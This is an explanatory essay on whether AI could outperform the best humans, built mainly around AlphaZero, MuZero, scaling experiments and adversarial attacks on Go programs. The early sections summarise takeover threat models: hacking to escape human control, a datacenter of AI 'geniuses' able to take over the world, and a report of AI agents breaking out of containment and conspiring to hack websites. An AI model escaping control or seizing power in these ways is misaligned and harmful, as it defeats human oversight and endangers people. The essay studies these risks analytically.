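# Whether AI could outperform the best humans at programming, hacking and scientific discovery, and what would follow

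## The claim, and what counts as outperforming humans

Computer programs can beat the best human players at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. The London company DeepMind introduced the best known of these programs, AlphaZero, in 2017. It learned all three games by playing against itself. Many people who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe expect machines to match the best people at programming, hacking and science too, and then keep improving.

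The argument makes three claims: machines have surpassed the best humans in games, they can do the same in programming, hacking and science, and a machine with those abilities would give great power to whoever holds it, or would have that power itself if nobody could control it. The first claim is documented, but the other two are open to dispute. Someone might accept that a machine could out-program everyone alive but doubt that it could do much with that skill.

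### Where the claim comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), decades before any machine could test it. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, he thought, spending twice as much would probably get them an ultraintelligent one.

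The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided this idea into particular skills in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Hacking would let it steal hardware and funds and escape human control, and technology research would give it weapons and surveillance. The list doesn't include programming separately, but software that improves itself has to do a lot of it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, objected that a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring an equally large gain in power.

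In *AGI ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, listed 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have. The first reason, in the research institute MIRI's edition, is that AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself, without learning from human games. The lack of human teaching did not hold it at the human level, and Yudkowsky concludes that "AGI will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed". Yudkowsky's second reason is that a sufficiently capable system with even a modest channel to the outside world would not have difficulty gaining overwhelming capabilities.

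Heads of AI companies now forecast a version of the claim. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thinks it could be one or two years away, though possibly much longer. He thinks such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technology and statecraft, and would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He does not think that choice is inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

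Some former sceptics have also changed their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that doubters twenty years ago said they would start to worry once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous open problems in mathematics. Aaronson writes that all of this had happened by September 2026, and that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

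These writers set quite different standards. Good compares the machine with any one person, Amodei with a Nobel laureate, and Yudkowsky with what the whole community of Go players had learned. Bostrom sets the highest standard, calling a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system could be better at hacking than any one person and still fall far short of that.

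### Some terms

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, somewhat like a child. This describes the systems of 2026 fairly well.

A neural network is a very long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent, say, a board position or a passage of text, multiplies and adds them using millions or billions of adjustable settings, and produces numbers that stand for a move or a word. A training program, not a person, sets their values. It starts with random settings, compares the network's output with the output it should have given, and shifts each setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats the comparison and adjustment an enormous number of times.

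Often there is no model answer to compare the system's output with, only a result, such as a lost game. In these cases developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further by reinforcement learning. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers give it tools, such as a web browser or a way to run commands on a computer, and let it work over many steps towards a goal.

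Reinforcement learning needs a source of rewards, which is why writing about AI progress so often mentions automatic checkers, programs that decide reliably and with little computation whether an answer is right. In chess, the rules are enough to judge the result. Programming has test suites, collections of small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. Mathematics has Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that chess supplies exact rules, an exact objective and exact feedback, and that an AI would need all of these before it could begin to invent a new hack. Most systems outside games are more ambiguous.

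Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) explains two ways a checker helps. Developers can use it during training to reward right answers, and the finished system can use it to keep working on a problem until the check passes.

### Better than which humans?

People have often used the word "superhuman" loosely. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language-processing systems had outperformed humans, and found faulty test data and comparisons that favoured the machines. It concluded that there was no real evidence that the systems were better than people, or the reverse. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that matched or beat people on the American bar exam, which did not mean it could practise law. Newer models have long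 since replaced the ones in both papers, but the criticisms of method still apply.

A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human at that task under stated conditions. The conditions matter a lot. Good noted in 1965 that a chess program might sometimes beat a grandmaster just by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which would be "a hollow victory", and suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. A short match can also mislead. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, analysed AlphaGo's play after it had won two games against a top professional, then added a note that the way it lost the fourth game had undone part of the analysis.

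The lowest standard for comparison is the typical professional. On a widely used scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, a "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms all of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places AlphaZero at the superhuman level but labels it "narrow" because its skill covers so few tasks. Performance at the 50th percentile is enough to disrupt a labour market, but arguments about catastrophe usually assume a higher level.

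The next comparison is with the best individual, and making it fair is expensive. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, all with the same computing budget, time limit and AI model to write their code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The human score on each task is the best of the attempts. Even this careful test compares AI with the best of a few well-prepared experts, which is a lower bar than the best person in the world. Most published comparisons give far less detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers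 to state what the human participants were expert in, how much time they had, which tools they could use and how their test differed from the AI's.

Programmers and scientists seldom work alone and never without tools, so a harder test than beating the best individual is beating the best team with its equipment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls human performance a moving target, because better technology makes people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one themselves and then asking it. If the team may use AI, the comparison is between an AI and people with an AI, and it measures whether the people still add anything.

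The most demanding standard compares AI with a whole field working for years. Genewein and colleagues set roughly this bar for superintelligence. In virtually every domain, the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must take a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't build an AI to do the work. Nobody can run this comparison. The nearest substitute is a problem that a field has failed to solve for decades, but then the answer is hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* finds no fully satisfactory way to judge a system that outdoes the collective efforts of humanity. In mathematics, a computer can check the proof. When OpenAI published a 166-page solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, probably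 no human had yet read and understood all of it, according to Aaronson, but an OpenAI model had verified the answer in Lean, a proof-checking program.

### Better in what way?

A machine can also outperform humans in different respects. The most obvious is quality, where its best answer is better than the best human answer, as when AlphaZero finds a stronger move. Most people probably picture this when they hear "superhuman", but a system can have large effects without surpassing the best human answers.

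One way to outperform humans is to work faster. A program that finds the same flaws in a bank's software as a top security researcher, but in an hour instead of a month, gives attackers or defenders something no researcher could. Speed has limits that quality does not, since an AI may have to wait for the physical world or slower software to respond. Amodei makes this reservation about the figure of 10 to 100 times human speed.

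How often people can use this ability depends on what it costs. According to Aaronson, the Navier–Stokes solution took at least about $15 million of computing, and few organisations can spend that on a theorem. But Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, in six years the Navier–Stokes computation would cost less than $4,000, and a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000. In ten years, the billion-dollar job would cost a little under $1,000.

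A developer can also duplicate an AI exactly, including whatever it has stored in memory, and run as many copies as the available computers allow. A human expert takes decades to train and cannot pass on all of that experience. A thousand copies are very useful if the job splits into a thousand parts, or if an automatic checker can pick out the best of a thousand attempts, but much less useful if they all miss the same things.

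Forecasters often combine these advantages. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that lets an AI company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing its coding tasks 30 times faster. Together, these give the company roughly 900 times its engineers' capacity for writing code. The definition excludes deciding which experiments are worth coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a simpler milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point with agents that never wrote a better program than its best engineer, if the agents were cheap and there were enough of them.

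Whether an AI outperforms humans can depend on what is measured, which humans it is compared with and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a bus company wants a timetable that keeps waiting times short, and has a reliable simulator to score proposals. A typical planner, given a week, gets the average wait down to 9 minutes. The best planner in the country gets it to 8, and a team of ten with its own software gets it to 7 in three months. The best method from forty years of research gets it to 6.5. An AI gets it to 8.5 in ten minutes for $5. It is faster and cheaper than all of them, and its timetable is better than the typical planner's but worse than the best planner's. The company then runs a thousand copies of the AI, each from a different starting point, and uses the simulator to pick the best timetable, which has an average wait of 7.5 minutes. For $5,000, the AI has now beaten every individual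 planner, but not the team or the best research method. Without the simulator, the company would have to test each timetable on real passengers for a month, and would have no quick way to find the best of the thousand.

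## How AlphaZero learned to beat every human player

Computers passed the best human chess players long before AlphaZero. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for the next twenty years. They searched millions of positions a second and scored each one with a formula that gave points for things like pawns and a safe king. Strong players and programmers tuned these formulas by hand, but nobody managed to write a good enough one for Go.

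DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks instead. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in March 2016. Both had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. AlphaZero extended its method to chess and shogi a few weeks later. Free programs on a home computer now play chess, shogi and Go far better than any professional, although people have beaten some strong Go programs by exploiting blind spots.

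### The network and the search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The network takes a position as a grid of numbers that records where the pieces stand, plus a few facts such as whether castling is still legal. It returns a list of probabilities, p, with one entry for each possible move, and a number, v, which estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. In chess, p has 4,672 entries, enough for any move by any piece from any square, and the program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero.

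AlphaZero looks ahead before choosing a move, rather than just playing the one with the highest probability. During training, it runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves and replies until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, producing move probabilities and a value estimate, v. The search stores the probabilities and passes v back up the line, changing its sign at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. For every move on the line, the search adds one to the visit count and updates the average value, Q.

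At each position along the way, the search follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to that move)

P is the probability that the network gave the move, "total visits" counts the visits to all moves from that position, and c sets how widely the search explores. In later versions, c grows slowly as visits add up. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is larger for moves with a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as the search returns to the same move.

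Suppose the total is 32 visits and c is 1.5. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has followed it 30 times, with an average value of 0.1. Move B has a probability of only 0.1, but its two visits averaged 0.3.

- Move A: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √32 / 31 ≈ 0.26
- Move B: 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.1 × √32 / 3 ≈ 0.58

Each of the thirty other moves has a probability of 0.01, no visits and a score of about 0.08. The search tries B. If this simulation ends in a bad position worth −0.6, B's average falls to 0 and its score to about 0.22, so the search goes back to A, which now scores 0.27. If B keeps doing well, the search visits it more often, and it can overtake the network's first choice.

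After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training games, it often picks a move at random instead, with probability proportional to its visits, and it adds noise to the move probabilities at the current position so that it sometimes explores moves it would otherwise ignore.

Traditional chess programs assume the best reply at every step, so one badly wrong evaluation can pass all the way up the search tree and decide the move. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggest that this is why a neural network works well with this kind of search.

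### Learning from its own games

The network starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides, using the search for every move, and at the end the rules of the game give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or 1. For each position in the game, the program stores z together with π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. Training then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

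(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A prediction of 0.9 would have given 0.01.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities were from the search's choices. Suppose the search split its visits evenly between two moves. If the network had given them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the term is about 1.20. If it had given them 0.5 each, the term is about 0.69, the lowest possible value in this case.

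The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, multiplied by a small constant c (different from the c in the search). It penalises large weights to make the network less likely to memorise its training games.

The search usually picks better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. Training teaches the network to favour those moves, so the next search starts from a better network. Training also uses the game's result, z, which the rules determine whatever the network predicted. Without it, the network and the search could come to agree on something false. In later systems for mathematics, a proof checker has the same role. The search also uses the rules to score any finished game it reaches, so the network can probably learn the values of late positions first and of earlier ones afterwards.

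The claim that AlphaZero used "no human knowledge" needs some qualification. DeepMind gave the program the complete rules, which it used to generate positions, list legal moves and score finished games. The designers matched the network's layout to the grid of the board and scaled the random noise in its search to the usual number of legal moves. They gave it no piece values, stored openings or examples of good play.

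### How strong was AlphaGo Zero?

The papers measure strength on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 50%, a 200-point gap means about 76%, and a 400-point gap means 10/11, or about 91%. Only differences between ratings matter. The scale also assumes that a player who beats the winner of a match would beat the loser too. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that this fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where ratings tell you nothing about who will win.

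AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds, for each move. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, using four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while its opponent used 48. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

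Silver and colleagues also tested the network without its search, letting it play whichever move had the highest probability:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. Without it, the network was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European champion, and by the Elo formula it would have scored about 2% against the program that beat Lee Sedol. A few seconds of search therefore raised AlphaGo Zero from roughly a strong professional's level to far beyond any human's. Search had also made the network itself strong, because the network learned from moves chosen using search.

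To see what human games would have added, the team trained a network of the same design on amateur games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, matching 54% of them compared with 49%. But it played worse, and the self-taught program overtook it within a day. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to not being limited by human knowledge.

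AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what humans knew about Go. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It sometimes learned things in an odd order, and was slow to master "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once.

### One method for three games

DeepMind made AlphaZero by removing most of the Go-specific parts of AlphaGo Zero. The new program no longer relied on the symmetry of the Go board, and it could handle draws. AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best player only when a new one won at least 55% of the games in a test match, while AlphaZero continually updated a single network. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

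Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), give these results:

| Game | Training time | Match opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% of games |

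Stockfish and Elmo were traditional champion programs for chess and shogi, respectively. AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish after 4 hours of training and Elmo after 2. In Go, it took 30 hours to overtake the program that beat Lee Sedol, so Yudkowsky's "about a day" is roughly right.

These times are short because DeepMind used so many chips. It ran 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than five years on one chip. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, according to the 2017 preprint. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

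The evidence that AlphaZero surpassed people is indirect, because its published matches were all against other programs. In Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero, which had beaten the program that beat Lee Sedol. In shogi, it beat Elmo, and programs such as Elmo had recently defeated human champions. In chess, it beat Stockfish, which was already widely accepted as stronger than any person. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Doggers interviewed for *AlphaZero Chess*, said he "wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish".

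### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The chess result above comes from a rematch. The 2017 preprint reported an earlier 100-game match, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected to the conditions, and Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, sent a detailed complaint to Chess.com.

Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, which was useless with a fixed minute. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quoted a researcher who found the choice odd, because most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game. Romstad added that the Stockfish version was a year old, ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected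 many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought "4 hours of learning" was highly misleading, given the hardware behind it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop.

The 2018 paper addressed most of this with 1,000 new games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship. In the first match, Stockfish had 1 gigabyte of memory for stored positions, according to the 2017 preprint. For the rematch, it had 32 gigabytes and could look up perfect play in simple endgames, as ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) reported. AlphaZero also won extra matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings, as well as matches that started from the opening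 positions of the 2016 championship.

AlphaZero won the rematch by a smaller margin. It took 57.45% of the points, a lead of about 52 Elo, compared with 64% and about 100 Elo in the first match. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, much as Romstad had predicted.

Nobody could make the hardware equal, because Stockfish could not use AlphaZero's chips and AlphaZero was not built for ordinary processors. AlphaZero's four TPUs were powerful, but ChessBase compared the speed of each to a $1,200 graphics card. AlphaZero still won when the team cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time.

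This argument was about whether a program trained through a few hours of self-play had beaten one built on decades of human engineering. By 2018 it had, by a modest margin. The argument did not cast doubt on machines' ability to beat people at chess, and Romstad himself described both programs as superhuman.

### MuZero: learning the rules for the search

To look five moves ahead, AlphaZero's search relied on the game's exact rules to compute the board position after each move. Many problems outside games have no exact rules for predicting the result of each action.

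DeepMind's next system, MuZero, no longer needed the rules of the game to search ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) lists three uses of the rules that were removed from the search: working out the position after a move, listing the legal moves there, and recognising that the game has ended. A learned model replaces all three. One network turns the current position into a set of numbers, and another uses those numbers and a proposed move to produce the next set. A third predicts move probabilities and an expected result from each set, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. Training requires only that the numbers lead to accurate predictions of moves, results and any points scored along the way, so they need not describe a board.

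MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search and self-play, and was likewise trained to predict the moves its search favoured and the final results of games. It could look ahead without being given the rules, but it still needed to play an enormous number of real games with clear results. In those games, the actual rules determined which moves were legal in the current position and who won.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, searching with its learned model of the game worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

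The team also tried MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method did not apply. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%, a record at the time. The testers were not the best players in the world, so this does not show that MuZero played better than the best humans. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before earning any points. The human tester averaged about 4,750. Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

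### Trading training for search

AlphaGo Zero needed both a good network and a good search, and developers can use computing power to improve either. Andy Jones measured how much extra computing power for one makes up for less for the other, using the board game Hex. Two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Hex is convenient because the rules are simple, the board can be any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

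Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and played saved versions of them against one another. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the time. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 2,400 times as much as a 5×5 board. Play improved smoothly, without a jump that might have marked a key insight. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

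Jones then varied the amount of search during play. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it was examining only one position per move. If training a program costs $1,000 and the search costs $15 a game, spending $10,000 on training instead would cut the search to $1 a game. The extra training would save $14 a game and pay for itself after about 640 games.

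Jones had expected computation during play to be much less useful than computation during training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

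## What the game results show and do not show about other fields

People who cite AlphaZero as a warning usually make four claims: human skill is not a natural limit, a system can surpass it without human examples, it can do so quickly, and the same will happen in other fields. AlphaZero directly supports the first three, at least for board games. The fourth also requires either that other fields offer a learning program the same conditions for learning that Go did, or that skill learned in one field carries over to others.

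### What AlphaZero shows directly

The best Go professionals had centuries of study behind them, but they were further from perfect play than someone could reasonably have believed before 2016. Ke Jie, the world's top player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017 and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has ever had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's was 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

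A single game in which AI outperforms the best humans is enough to refute the idea that human skill is always the upper limit. But it doesn't show how far AI could surpass people in other fields. In noughts and crosses, AI can't surpass people at all, because any careful adult can already play perfectly.

AlphaZero also shows that a program can surpass people without studying their games. Marcus (2018) argues in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepMind overstated the extent to which the program started from a blank slate, but the help DeepMind built in did not include examples of good play. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, explains that a system that learns by imitating people has difficulty surpassing them, while one that learns from rewards can find moves nobody has taught it.

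How long programs took to surpass the best humans depends on the starting point. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the program that beat Lee Sedol. Go programs as a whole took longer, improving steadily from about 2006 before AlphaGo's sudden advance. Chess took longer still. Herbert Simon, who helped write an early chess program, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that Yudkowsky was probably overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

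AlphaZero shows that a program can pass the best humans within days once developers have the right method and enough chips, but not that they will find the method quickly. A program can also pass human level quickly without a sudden leap in learning. In Jones's experiments with Hex, play improved smoothly with computation, but a program that improves this way will still pass human level very quickly if its developer adds computation very quickly.

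### What Go supplied

The argument for other fields depends on what made AlphaZero's training possible. Go supplied five things:

- Exact rules, so the program always knew which moves were legal.
- A perfect simulator. A game inside a computer is the same as a game on a wooden board, so whatever AlphaZero learned in training also worked in a match.
- A clear winner. Nobody had to decide how to score a game.
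- Nearly free trials. A lost game cost a little electricity, so AlphaZero could play millions of them.
- An opponent that improved with the learner. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion, and a champion learns little from beating beginners. A copy of the program was always about equally strong.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes what happens when some of these are missing. Simulations of robot arms leave out details of how surfaces touch, so a robot still needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. A driverless car has no single score to maximise, since it must reach its destination, obey the law and weigh risks to human life. Even a simple goal can be the wrong one. Microsoft built a chatbot, Tay, to engage people on Twitter. It began posting racist insults, which met that goal very well,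 and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

The method can work in a field that lacks some of Go's features. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but a program called Libratus learned the game by playing against itself, and in January 2017 it finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days. In 2018, Quanta Magazine described the video game *StarCraft II*, where players see only part of the map, as still beyond AI. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level the next year.

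Varoquaux reduces the requirements to two, fast trials and an easy way to check whether one has won, and names mathematics as the next candidate. Mathematics has no opponent to play against, but proof checkers can verify whether a proof is correct. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution suggests that he was right about mathematics. AlphaZero is much weaker evidence that AI could outperform the best humans in fields where each trial takes months, such as testing drugs on patients.

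The other possible route is transfer, in which skill at one task improves performance at another. AlphaZero showed no transfer between games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls it surprising that one design could master games as different as chess, shogi and Go, and credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. The training method was general, but DeepMind trained each network from scratch, and nothing the chess network learned helped with shogi. The chess network could not even make a move in Go, because its list of possible outputs contains only chess moves. Other game programs did better at transfer, such as DeepMind's IMPALA, which learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional tasks and seemed to improve at some games by practising others.

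AlphaZero's results therefore give good reason to expect superhuman programs in fields with similar conditions, with a separate program built for each field. They provide almost no evidence that a program trained to write software would also become good at biology or politics.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. AlphaGo Zero restarted the argument in October 2017.

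Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, thought AlphaGo Zero's success favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson's view, a lab could not pull far ahead because good AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge, and its design was simpler than those of its predecessors. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But if Hanson's defence was now that even a very fast thinker would be slow to learn some facts about the real world, Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down, because he thought the world would end if it was wrong.

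Hanson replied that the dispute was about breadth. Foom requires one small system to beat everyone else across a range of tasks about as wide as the economy, and a Go program's range is no wider than an ordinary software product's. For decades, computer science has produced simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that beat people at narrow jobs, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Software that does many things well has usually been a complicated combination of such tools, built by many people, so Hanson expected no team to get very far ahead. He said the best evidence would be how complex systems turned out to be when they were both strong and broad.

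Hanson was right that a Go program could not settle a question about breadth. The kind of evidence he asked for has since mostly contradicted him, because language models use one fairly simple design to write essays, programs and proofs. His expectation about teams has held up better, since several companies now have models of similar strength.

### Strong on average, weak against an attacker

Even in Go, a superhuman program can lose to a weak opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, although it lost to human amateurs.

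The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team needed to run the network but not to see its settings. A new attacker would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

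An early attacker got KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and at that point the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Another attacker, trained against the repaired KataGo, found a deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

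In the 1,000 games, KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the team estimates makes it much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

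A program can have an excellent rating despite a serious weakness, because a rating measures average results against the usual opponents. Suppose a program badly misjudges one position in a million, and each game passes through 200 positions. Against ordinary opponents, the flaw turns up in about one game in 5,000 and barely affects the rating. An opponent who knows how to reach such a position can do so in nearly every game. Self-play may never correct the flaw, because neither copy has learned to steer the game toward such positions.

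KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table gives the results when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
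|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-made ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

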